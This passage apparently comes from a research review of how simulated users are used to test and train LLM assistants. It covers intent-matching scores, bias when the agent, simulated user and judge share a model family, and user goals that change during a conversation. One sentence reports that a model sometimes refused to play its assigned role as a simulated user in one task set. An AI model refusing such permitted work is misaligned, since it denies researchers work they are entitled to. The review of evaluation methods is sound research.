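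In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell the simulated user what kind of move to make next, such as supplying information, correcting a misunderstanding or accepting the answer. Without this instruction, GPT-4o made the same kind of move as the real user 51% of the time and UserLM 37%. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because several moves can make sense at the same point. But even when the prompt named the move, GPT-4o made it only 77% of the time and UserLM 45%. A model the researchers trained for the purpose reached 87%. That lead may be somewhat inflated, since the same language model labelled the training data, supplied part of the reward and checked the results.

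### Judging a simulated user by the assistant it trains

None of these measures shows how much a given difference matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) answer this for one purpose, training, by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and comparing the results. One simulated user is a language model prompted to act as a person. Another is the same model trained further on the human messages in WildChat, much like UserLM. Everything else stays the same, including the model judges that supply the reward.

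The table shows the judges' scores, out of 100, when each assistant met each kind of simulated user.

| Assistant | Tested with the prompted user | Tested with the user trained on human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the user trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The first training method looks excellent when researchers test the assistant with the same simulated user it trained with, and much worse when they test it with a different one. The flight-booking strategies of 2005 had a similar one-sided weakness, in that strategies trained with the more lifelike simulated user carried over to the simpler one, but those trained with the simpler user did not carry over to the more lifelike one.

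The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece. Participants saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user over the original in 50.6% of choices, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the more lifelike user in 58.1% of choices against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the prompted user.

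Training with a prompted user may still be useful, since the people tested only the simplest version of it. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, that version beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. A version that began with real opening messages and had varied personas won 61.3%, and the one trained on human messages won 68.4%. People did prefer CollabLLM to the original model, and it was also trained with a prompted user, but under a different reward.

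Using a larger model for the simulated user helped only when that model was trained on human data. Increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's win rate on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%, whereas a larger prompted model brought no significant gain. WildBench comes from the same source as the human data, which may inflate these win rates, but the test with people doesn't have this weakness.

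Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure takes a lot of resources, since each simulated user requires a round of training and ideally a study with people. It also measures something different from the τ-bench comparisons. A simulated user who is harder to deal with than most people might train a good assistant but produce benchmark scores that are too low.

### People with borrowed goals

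In both τ-bench studies, the people were role-players who, like the MultiWOZ workers, had no stake in the outcome. One card in *Lost in Simulation* describes a lottery winner who wants to upgrade everything in an order to the most expensive version, which the participant would never have to pay for. The studies therefore test how people express a goal they were given, but can't test how people act on their own goals, for example whether a customer would object to the price, settle for a substitute or go elsewhere.

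The instructions and checks kept participants close to the card. Seshadri and colleagues told participants to complete every request and not to invent information. Zhou and colleagues had a language model review each conversation and kept only those in which the participant followed the card with reasonable effort. This is a sensible guard against careless work, but it also removes some of the ways people differ from a program that follows instructions.

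The agent's success rate with real customers could be higher or lower than the 63.6% it achieved with role-players. Role-players may overlook a wish on their card, which could explain some of the failures that the researchers blamed on customers. Real customers are less likely to overlook their own wishes, but they may be less patient or less clear. On the Pittsburgh bus line in 2007, real callers completed fewer calls than recruited callers did.

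The other studies come closer to people's own goals. WildChat contains requests people made for their own reasons, and the writers and maths students in the remaining studies could at least choose a topic or problem that interested them. But a language model had to infer the intent behind the WildChat requests from the conversations afterwards. The writers answered a few questions about their plans before they began. Their answers record part of what they wanted, but not enough for a program to check the finished text.

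## When the simulated user and the agent share a model family

A simulated user can distort a ranking if it helps some agents more than others, whereas raising every agent's score by 10 points does little harm. The obvious candidates for extra help are agents from the simulated user's own model family, meaning models from the same developer that share a lineage. Such pairings are common, and in the τ²-bench error counts and GPT-4o's UserBench results, the same model played both the user and the agent.

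### Four ways to gain from a relative

An agent may guess a hidden intent correctly because a related model wrote it. In SpecBench, many of the answers that count as the user's intent are probably defaults of the language model that supplied them. An agent with the same defaults can predict those answers without asking.

The agent and the simulated user may also phrase and interpret messages in similar ways. Suppose the diner from the first section wants to spend at most 30 dollars a head, and the simulated user says only "nothing too fancy". An agent from the same model family may take this to mean about 30 dollars, while one from another family would assume 50. The first agent's booking would then pass an outcome check, even though that agent might misread a person who used the same words.

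If the simulated user reviews the work, it may too easily accept work by an agent from its own model family because it would have done the same thing. This raises the score only if the user's approval counts towards it. In SWE-Interact, the simulated developer supplies requirements by objecting, so a lenient developer would hurt the agent by revealing fewer of them. That might help explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did worse there with a Claude developer than with a GPT one, though the Claude developer may inspect code less closely regardless of which agent wrote it.

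Finally, a model judge may favour the style of an agent from its own model family. This can affect scores for emails and specifications, but not for bookings that a program checks.

All four routes can operate without a model deliberately favouring others from its own family. They need different remedies because replacing the judge, for example, doesn't help if the agent makes the same guesses as the model that wrote the intent.

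### One agent with several simulated users

Besides their study with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent, three times with each of four models as the customer.

| Simulated customer | GPT-4o agent's success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

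The score depends on which model simulates the user. A developer who switched the simulated user from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 between two releases could report a 9-point gain without having changed the agent.

This isn't evidence for or against family bias, though. GPT-4o did worse with itself than with two of the other three customers, but Sonnet 4.5 may simply be an easier customer for every agent. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second agent. If A and B are agents from different families, and *a* and *b* are simulated users from the same two families, the relevant quantity is a difference of differences:

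*D* = [S(A, *a*) − S(B, *a*)] − [S(A, *b*) − S(B, *b*)],

where S is the agent's success rate. *D* is positive if A's lead over B is larger with A's relative as the user than with B's. The GPT-4o agent gained 8.1 points when Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the customer. If a Claude agent had gained 8.1 points from the same switch, *D* would be zero. If it had gained 15, *D* would be about 7.

It is also unclear why Sonnet 4.5 was the easiest customer. It is more capable, but it may also have seen the tasks in training, since τ-bench appeared in June 2024, a month after the version of GPT-4o used here. A customer that already knows a task could steer the agent towards the right result.

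The success rate varied least when GPT-4o played both agent and customer, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest that a closer match between the two may make results more stable. Three runs are too few to tell, because standard deviations as far apart as 1.2 and 3.3 would occur almost a quarter of the time even if results with GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 were equally variable.

Two later studies also tested a single agent with several simulated users. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, handicapped in some versions, on τ²-bench's retail tasks. It succeeded in 32% of 216 conversations with a Sonnet 4.5 user and in 21% with a GPT-5.4 user. The agent did better with the user from its own family, but because only one agent was tested, this could again be because GPT-5.4 is harder for any agent to serve.

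In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers. The customer's model family made little difference for this agent, whose success rate ranged from 82.4% to 84.4% across the three. The rate with human customers was 63.6%, but that figure is identical to the one in Zhou and colleagues' earlier study and may come from it, in which case the agent may have been a different model.

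### Replacing the simulated user and the judge together

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested enough combinations to calculate *D*. The benchmark includes 38 consultations in which the user reveals important facts only when asked. In one, a borrower wants advice on paying off part of a mortgage early, and the agent has up to eight rounds to find out the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and the number of instalments already paid.

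Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and judges the result. To check for bias, the researchers gave both roles to Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 and repeated the consultations with three agents. They ran new consultations because rescoring the old ones with a new judge would have kept Claude as the user. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed on all three attempts.

| Agent | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
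|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 (68.4%) | 24 (63.2%) | 19 (50.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 (65.8%) | 22 (57.9%) | 13 (34.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 (60.5%) | 21 (55.3%) | 18 (47.4%) |

The paper gives only the percentages, but each of them is a whole number of tasks out of 38. One task is therefore worth 2.6 points. The differences of differences are:

| Pair of families | Calculation in tasks | *D* in percentage points |
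|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | (26 − 23) − (19 − 18) = 2 | +5.3 |
| Claude and Gemini | (26 − 25) − (24 − 22) = −1 | −2.6 |
| Gemini and GPT | (22 − 21) − (13 − 18) = 6 | +15.8 |

Two of these results amount to a difference of only one or two tasks. In the normal setting, each agent passed between 8 and 11 of the 38 tasks on some attempts but not all, so a rerun could easily change each count by about two. Since *D* combines four counts, its typical error would be about √(4 × 2²) = 4 tasks, or 10.5 points. The largest result is only one and a half times that, and the largest of three results is more likely to be large by chance. The experiment is therefore compatible with both no family bias and a bias big enough to reorder agents a few points apart.

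Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points when Claude fills both roles and by the same margin when Gemini, a neutral reference, fills them, so there is no sign that Claude gains from its own family. The lead shrinks to 2.6 points only when GPT fills the roles. Ye and colleagues instead compare Claude's lead over the runner-up, which is 2.6 points with Claude in both roles, 5.3 with Gemini and 2.6 with GPT. They argue that a bias towards Claude would make this lead largest with Claude in both roles. But the runner-up changes from Gemini to GPT when GPT fills the roles, so it is better to keep the rival fixed.

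The GPT column also accounts for the large result for Gemini and GPT. Gemini leads GPT by 5.3 points in the Claude column and by 2.6 in its own, but trails by 13.2 in GPT's. GPT-5.4 may favour itself, or Gemini 3.1 Pro may do badly with this user and judge. The pass mark could exaggerate either effect. An attempt passes at a score of 75%, and all three agents averaged between 79% and 80.2% on these tasks in the normal setting. A slightly stricter judge could therefore push many attempts below the mark, especially for an agent with many scores just above it.

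People wrote the goals for these consultations, so shared guesses between agent and author are unlikely to affect the results. The judge checks the agent's questions against a list of facts fixed in advance, which leaves less room for bias in scoring them, but it also rates the final answer. The user and the judge changed together, so the experiment can't show whether an agent communicates well with a user from its own family or is overrated by a judge from that family. Each family also had only one model, so the "related" user was always the same model as the agent, and any advantage might not extend to other models in the family.

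### Related judges

More is known about judges, because researchers can have several models rate the same finished work. The difficulty is that a judge may rate its relatives highly because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate the work too, and fitted a regression that in simplified form is

judge's rating = *δ* + *β* × human rating + *γ* (if the judge wrote it) + *λ* (if a relative wrote it).

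Here *δ* is how generous the judge is in general and *β* is how closely it follows the human ratings. In the researchers' example, *δ* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40, a difference equal to *γ*.

The study used 5,364 answers and summaries from nine models, which also served as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own work, and the Claude and GPT judges overrated work by other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own work. The effects were small, but most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of about 0.02 was enough to matter when comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All nine models are now old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current judges.

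GAUGE reports newer figures from judges that rated customer-service conversations on a 7-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the corresponding difference was 0.67 points.

Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference by the Claude judges. The GPT judges could have produced the same number by underrating Claude agents, and the rankings give some support to that reading. The outcome check ranked Claude Opus 4.6, run at two randomness settings, first and second among 25 agents. Opus 4.8 as judge ranked these two agents fourth and sixth, and GPT-5.5 ranked them eighth and ninth. The judges also considered the quality of service, so the outcome check isn't a perfect reference, but Opus 4.8 doesn't appear to have ranked these agents too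 high.

The researchers also replaced the simulated customer for all 25 agents. The rank agreement between the Opus 4.8 judge and the outcome check was 0.94 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 0.93 with GPT-5.4. This supports their conclusion that the judge's agreement with the outcome check doesn't depend on the customer's model family.

The fact that the order of the agents stays the same is much weaker evidence. If GPT agents did better with a GPT customer, both the judge's ratings and the outcome check could reflect this, and the two would still agree. The agents' success rates also ranged from 28% to 87%, so an advantage of a few points would hardly affect the correlation. The paper's main results are about how the judge's ratings relate to success, which is a separate question.

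### Agents trained with a relative

An agent could also pick up a model family's habits by training with a simulated user from that family. Phan and colleagues trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, a model they had trained to imitate people. As in the cross-simulator tests of 2005, they then tested both agents with simulated users that neither had trained with, using nine other user models and eight sets of tasks.

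The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the agent trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of the nine models, averaging 29.54 to 26.10. If training with GPT-5.5 gave an agent an advantage with other GPT models, the gap should have been smallest with GPT-5.6. It was 4.25 points there, compared with an average of 3.33 for the other eight. The smallest gap, 1.46 points, was with Claude Opus 5, which sometimes refused to play its part in one set of tasks.

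This is only modest evidence against a lasting family advantage from training, because the two training users weren't entirely unrelated. GPT-5.5 had scored MIMESIS's behaviour while MIMESIS was being trained, so both agents had some indirect exposure to GPT's preferences. MIMESIS is also built on Qwen3.5, so it shares a model family with the agent it trained. The tests with other users show that the agent learned more than how to satisfy a user from its own family. They don't show whether the shared base made training easier, since the researchers didn't repeat the training with an agent from another family.

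A simulated user's behaviour can depend even on another developer's agent, if it learned from that agent's conversations. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses simulated users trained with labels that describe how a whole conversation turned out, such as whether the customer bought something. These labels partly reflect what the recorded agent did. In the paper's example, a good recommendation leads to a sale 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the recorded agent made each equally often. Half of the recorded conversations therefore end in a sale, and the simulated customer learns to buy half the time, even from a new agent that always makes the good recommendation. Tests with such a user would underestimate any agent that is better than the recorded one.

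### A crossed experiment

To separate the four routes, researchers would have to vary the author of the intent, the simulated user, the agent and the judge independently. With Claude, GPT and Gemini, each family would write hidden intents for the same opening requests, and people would write a fourth set. Each family would also supply users and agents, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 kinds of conversation. Every judge could rate all of the results, so adding judges wouldn't require more conversations. The analysis could extend the regression from *Play Favorites*:

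score = task + author + user + agent + judge + *g* (if author and agent are related) + *u* (if user and agent are related) + *j* (if judge and agent are related).

The first five terms account for differences in things such as task difficulty, user harshness and judge leniency, so *g* measures the benefit of shared guesses and *j* measures the judge's favouritism. But *u* combines the effects of shared phrasing and easy acceptance. Separating these two effects requires further tests, and similar tests could check *g* and *j*.

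| Route | Test | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shared guesses | Agents work from the opening request alone and can't ask questions | They match intents written by relatives more often |
| Shared phrasing | An unrelated model rewords every message without changing its content | The advantage with a related user shrinks |
| Easy acceptance | Every simulated user reviews the same finished work, some of it known to be wrong | Users accept more wrong work from related agents |
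| Favouritism by the judge | Every judge rates the same results, which people or an outcome check also score | Judges overrate related agents |

The study should include at least two models from each family, to distinguish a model's advantage when paired with a copy of itself from its advantage when paired with another model from the same family.

The experiment would need about 600 tasks, 16 times as many as Claw-Eval's 38, because the typical error has to fall from 10.5 points to about 2.6 before a *D* of 5.3 can be distinguished from noise, and error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The crossed design repeats each pairing of agent and user with four sets of intents, so 150 opening requests might be enough if the sets behave like separate tasks. With three attempts at each, that makes 36 × 150 × 3 = 16,200 conversations. Ye and colleagues report costs of 51 to 63 cents per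 attempt for these three agents on their tool-use tasks. At that price, the agents' side would cost about 9,000 dollars.

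## Intentions that change or take shape during the conversation, 2026

In the tests described so far, the hidden intent *g* exists before the agent says anything. The experimenters write it, remove it from a complete task or infer it from a recording, and the agent has to find it. But people often have no settled preference until they look at the options, so an answer key written beforehand may contain a preference that no real user would have formed yet.

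In a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when a question calls for one, and that the form of the question affects the result. Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments on preference reversals, in which he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets. One would probably pay a small prize, and the other had a small chance of paying a large one. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. Those two answers can't both reflect one stored ranking. An agent that asks a traveller to choose between two hotels might therefore make a different booking from one that asks how much each is worth to them.

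Donald Schön, who studied professionals at work, similarly describes in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) how a designer sketches a building, notices consequences nobody had planned, and revises the project's aims along with the drawing. The client may end up approving a design they want but couldn't have described before seeing the sketches.

### Unstated, undiscovered, changed or created

The diner who wants a table for Friday could be in any of four situations.

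| The diner's intent is | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet stated | The diner knows that six people are coming but hasn't said so | Ask |
| Not yet discovered | The diner sees a photo of a courtyard and realises that they want to eat outdoors | Show examples |
| Changed | Two guests cancel, so the diner needs a table for four | Notice, and drop the old number |
| Created by the interaction | The agent suggests three restaurants by the river, and the diner comes to want a river view | Unclear, because the agent's suggestions help to decide what counts as right |

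A transcript may not show whether an agent discovered a preference or created it. That depends on what the diner would have wanted after talking to a different agent. If the diner would have ended up wanting a courtyard whatever the agent showed first, the preference already existed. But if an agent that suggested rooftop bars would have left the same diner wanting a rooftop, there was no fact about the river for anyone to find. This is hard to test because the same person can't try a second agent without being influenced by the first conversation.

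### A tree of intents

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues released DiscoverLLM, a method for training assistants. It includes a simulated user that models preferences a person would recognise but can't yet express.

Each simulated user starts from a finished story, article or drawing. A language model lists the specific requirements that the work meets, restates them in more and more general terms, and arranges them in trees with the most general at the top. A work has about 27 intents on average, in five or six trees that each cover an aspect such as subject or tone. Crowd workers checked 314 links between a general intent and a more specific one. They judged that both intents concerned the same aspect in 86% of cases, and that the lower intent was meaningfully more specific in 85% of those.

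An intent is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The simulated user can state a discovered intent and hint at an emerging one. Otherwise it can only say that something feels wrong. An intent becomes available once the user has discovered the one above it. If *I*ₜ is the set of discovered intents at turn *t*, then

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {available intents that the agent's reply raises or satisfies}.

Near misses also count, for 0.25 points each. Each intent has a threshold that the program draws at random between 0 and 1. If the points from a reply exceed the threshold, the intent moves up one state. Otherwise, the program subtracts the points from the threshold, so near misses add up over several turns.

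For example, the finished work might be a poem about a cat, while the simulated user's intent so far is only "an animal". The tree runs from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat", and the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6.

| Turn | Agent's reply | Effect on the tree | What the user can say next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a poem about a dog | "A pet" becomes discovered. The dog is a near miss for "a cat", whose threshold falls to 0.35. | It likes having a pet in the poem, but perhaps another kind |
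| 2 | Asks what kind of pet | None | It isn't sure |
| 3 | Offers openings about a rabbit, a parrot and a cat | "A cat" becomes discovered | It wants the cat |

If the third reply had offered only the rabbit and the parrot, the two near misses would have been worth 0.5 points, more than 0.35. "A cat" would have become emerging, and the user could have hinted at something more independent.

The question in turn 2 is sensible and on the right subject. Under VagueBench's disclosure rule, it would match a hidden detail, and the simulated user would answer "a cat". Here the user doesn't know the answer, so the question produces no useful information.

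### Why asking questions did worse

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to help the user discover more intents, with a penalty for long replies. They compared the trained models with the original models, both with and without a prompt to help the user explore, and with CollabLLM, which is also based on Llama. Conversations lasted five turns. The table gives the discovery score, which is the percentage of intents discovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered.

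| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, prompted to help the user explore | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, trained with DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, original | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, prompted to help the user explore | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, trained with DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

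The gains were modest, and no model's final work satisfied more than 39% of the most specific intents. The prompt helped Qwen somewhat because it led Qwen to offer concrete options. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. CollabLLM had the same problem because its training had mainly taught it to ask questions.

In creative writing, the original Qwen only developed or revised a single draft in 91% of three-turn stretches, even when the user was plainly lost. A version trained only to copy good conversations had the opposite problem and often kept offering alternatives. The best version offered options while the user was vague and developed one of them once the user had a direction.

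Questions did poorly partly because Kim and colleagues designed a simulated user who can't answer general ones, whereas CollabLLM's simulated user has the finished article and can answer nearly anything. Each method did well with the kind of user it assumed. But DiscoverLLM's models also matched or beat the others with CollabLLM's simulated user, so learning to offer options doesn't seem to have weakened their ability to clarify.

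Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Among those who used the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted version. If each group had 25 people, the difference between the DiscoverLLM version and the original was one person. Users of the DiscoverLLM version were satisfied earlier in the conversation. Some said it seemed to anticipate their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming. The study didn't include CollabLLM, so it offers little evidence on whether people prefer options to questions.

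### Forming a preference or revealing it slowly

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulated user whose intent takes shape gradually. A POMDP is a model of decisions under uncertainty, the kind that Schatzmann and colleagues' dialogue system used in 2007. The agent sees only the conversation. It does not see the complete task, which never changes, or the user's current intent, which a language model moves closer to that task after each exchange.

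In one shopping task the product is a toy excavator. The vaguest version of the user begins with "I need something to keep him busy", and the most concrete one mentions a small child who loves construction vehicles. After each turn, in a separate thread, the agent ranks 15 candidate products. When it commits to one, its reward is

1.5 × *r* − 0.02 × *T*,

where *r* runs from 1 if the right product is first to 0 if it is last, and *T* is the number of turns. With the vaguest users, the 14 models tested put the right task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks on average. Random guessing would manage 7%.

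The researchers then kept the simulated user's intent fixed. On shopping tasks with the most concrete users, this raised GPT-5.4's reward from 0.98 to 1.22 (the paper's table gives the first figure as 1.00) and shortened its conversations from 10.2 turns to 8.1. The shorter conversations account for only 0.04 of the gain. Most of it comes from better rankings, equivalent to moving the right product up by nearly two places.

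Dai and colleagues conclude that gradual evolution is essential for imitating people. They also tested three of the agents with human users, who each described something they had already bought.

| Agent | Reward with people | Simulated user, evolving intent | Simulated user, no evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

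The evolving user is closer to people for the two Qwen models, while the user without evolution is closer for GPT-5.4. On balance, the evolving user is the closer match in the table. But these people already knew which product they meant, so they weren't forming a preference. The evolving user seems to capture how slowly people reveal something they already know. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate the vaguest intents with people.

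In another experiment, 50 people took the agent's place and questioned the simulated user about five products. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, but with so few products and sessions, that lead could be due to chance. People also earned a lower average reward than any of the models, because when they were wrong, the right product was often far down their list. The evidence that people asked good questions is stronger, because the models' median success rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read the people's conversations instead of their own.

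### Changes with a known ending

If a user changes their mind, the right answer may change too, and the answer key has to change with it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) take a task with a known answer, make it the user's last request, and write an earlier history that leads up to it. The original check then still applies to the agent's final answer.

In the restaurant example, the final request would be for a table for six on Friday. The user might first say Saturday and later correct it to Friday. The conversation might begin with a different task, such as finding a cinema for the same group, and the user might mention the vegan guest only near the end. In the main experiment, each conversation had two such late details, two corrections and two switches of task, spread over up to seven turns.

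The table gives success rates in per cent, first when the model received the complete task at once and then when the intent evolved.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

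GPT-5.1 easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn on the software tasks, mostly by searching the code, so its score of zero there doesn't mean that it always lost track of the user. DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200 because it tended to hit the lower one, so the software scores partly reflect this difference in limits.

In maths, late details and corrections did little harm on their own. GPT-5.5 scored 96% with two late details and 97% with two corrections, but 87.5% with two switches of task. On other tasks, late details alone could do far more damage, cutting GPT-5.5's web search score from 65% to 46% and GPT-5.1's software score from 72% to 50%. On database queries with switches, Tack and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75% by restating the user's current intent at every turn, compared with 80% on the complete task. Losing track of the goal therefore seems to explain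 much of the loss, though the earlier conversation does harm even when the goal is restated.

The test is easier for an agent than a real change of mind would be. The simulated user follows a script and announces every change with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", so the agent never has to notice a change on its own. Only the last answer counts towards the score, so an agent could get all the earlier requests wrong and still pass.

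### Changes the user doesn't announce

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that appeared in September 2026. It adapts tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. The simulated user makes a faulty opening request, has limited patience, and may change goals without announcing it.

The researchers use an intent graph to keep the changing goals checkable. Each point in the graph is a goal with a verified outcome, and each link is a permitted change. For example, a shopper who wants black wide-leg jeans in 3X-Large for under 20 dollars might add a requirement for faux fur, drop the size, switch from black to grey, or move to a different jeans task. When the shopper moves to another point, the scorer uses that point's answer key.

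The standard user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses up 2 points and each rejected proposal uses up 4, while searching the shop uses none. An agent can therefore ask five questions, or make two wrong proposals and ask one question. When it has too few points left for another question, it has to submit its best answer.

The standard user's goal can change once. The change is pending from the start and has a 60% probability of happening, either after the user answers the agent's first question or just before the scorer checks the agent's first proposal. A question about a relevant topic can also trigger it. The user doesn't mention the change but answers later questions according to the new goal. This can be unfair to an agent that immediately proposes the right product, because the goal may change just before the check, before the agent has had any sign of it. The agent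 can try again, with 4 fewer points of patience.

Zhang and colleagues also separate two ways to succeed. A success is earned if the agent had learned every hidden requirement before its final answer, and inferred if it hadn't. If *S* is the agent's score on a task, then

earned = average of *S* × [all hidden requirements known]

inferred = average of *S* × [at least one unknown],

where a bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the average covers tasks that had hidden requirements at the end. If the restaurant agent learns the party size, diet and budget, its success is earned. If it asks only about party size and picks a place that happens to be cheap and have vegan dishes, its success is inferred. An inferred success may come from a sensible guess as well as from luck. An earned one doesn't always come from asking, because details found in the shop's records count too.

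The table compares three agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The third keeps a list of the user's requirements, checks its answer against that list, and records which questions worked in earlier tasks. The last two columns apply when the goal can change.

| Tasks | Agent | Success, fixed goal (%) | Success, goal can change (%) | Earned (%) | Inferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Can't ask | 61.6 | 52.5 | – | – |
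| WebShop | Asks freely | 62.5 | 54.8 | 19.2 | 31.4 |
| WebShop | Keeps a list and notes | 62.7 | 58.0 | 28.9 | 26.0 |
| Retail | Can't ask | 73.4 | 49.9 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Retail | Asks freely | 86.9 | 67.6 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Retail | Keeps a list and notes | 86.4 | 71.4 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| Airline | Can't ask | 56.9 | 46.6 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| Airline | Asks freely | 62.5 | 55.3 | 18.7 | 33.7 |
| Airline | Keeps a list and notes | 63.1 | 59.5 | 20.8 | 30.1 |

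Asking made little difference on WebShop, where an agent that couldn't ask came within six points of the best one, but it helped far more in retail. Changing goals hurt every agent and altered how they succeeded. In retail, the third agent's earned success fell from 69.3% with fixed goals to 36.5% with changing ones, while its inferred success rose from 12.6% to 30.9%. When it failed after a change that affected the right answer, 74% of its final answers would have satisfied the user's previous goal. On WebShop that figure was 8%, so most failures there had other causes.

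When the third agent used GPT-5.5, 76% of its WebShop questions were about something still hidden, but it learned all the hidden requirements in only 13% of tasks. It did slightly worse overall than the GPT-5.5 agent that asked freely.

To see whether such problems occur in practice, Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. Sessions with a mismatch took more tool calls and received lower ratings than comparable sessions without one. The judges found all four kinds of goal change and all the main kinds of faulty request. However, the 23.7% includes both users who changed their minds and users who expressed themselves badly, and the intents came from the platform's own annotations, so they may not match what users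 had in mind.

### Are fixed goals a fair simplification?

Fixed goals may still be defensible, even though preferences can shift, if most users don't shift much within a single task. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They read all 75 conversations from their study and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. However, these were short writing tasks with nothing at stake, and a reader can spot a reversal only if the person mentions it.

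A fixed goal might also be good enough for ranking agents, even if it makes them all look better than they are. In Drift-Bench++, the agent that couldn't ask came last in all three sets of tasks, whether or not goals could change. But the fixed version doesn't show the benefit of keeping track of the goal. The two retail agents that could ask scored the same with fixed goals and four points apart with changing ones.

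Tack and colleagues' results are less reassuring. The nine models they tested ranked almost identically on the complete and evolving versions of the web search tasks, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.98, but on database queries ρ was only about 0.2. Several models had nearly equal scores on the database queries, so chance accounts for some of the change in ranking, but probably not for DeepSeek V3.2's fall from third place to last. The complete version gives the agent everything at once, so this comparison measures the combined effect of late details and changed goals.

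The simplification is hardest to defend for writing and design. CollabLLM beat its original model when the simulated user had a finished article to consult, but fell slightly behind it in all three of DiscoverLLM's tasks, where the user had to discover what it wanted. A developer who tests only with fully formed intents could conclude that an assistant should ask more questions, even if a few rough drafts would help its users more.

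### Preferences the agent helped to create

The objection also applies to DiscoverLLM, because its tree of intents is complete before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues concede that they model the discovery of intents, not their construction. Their agent can bring out only what the user is already disposed to want, whereas it would have more influence over a real user with no initial direction. The other tests have the same limit. Dai and colleagues' complete task never changes, and Tack and colleagues write the final request before the earlier ones. In Drift-Bench++, an agent's question can prompt a change, but the program picks the new goal at random from a prepared set so that the agent can't steer the user.

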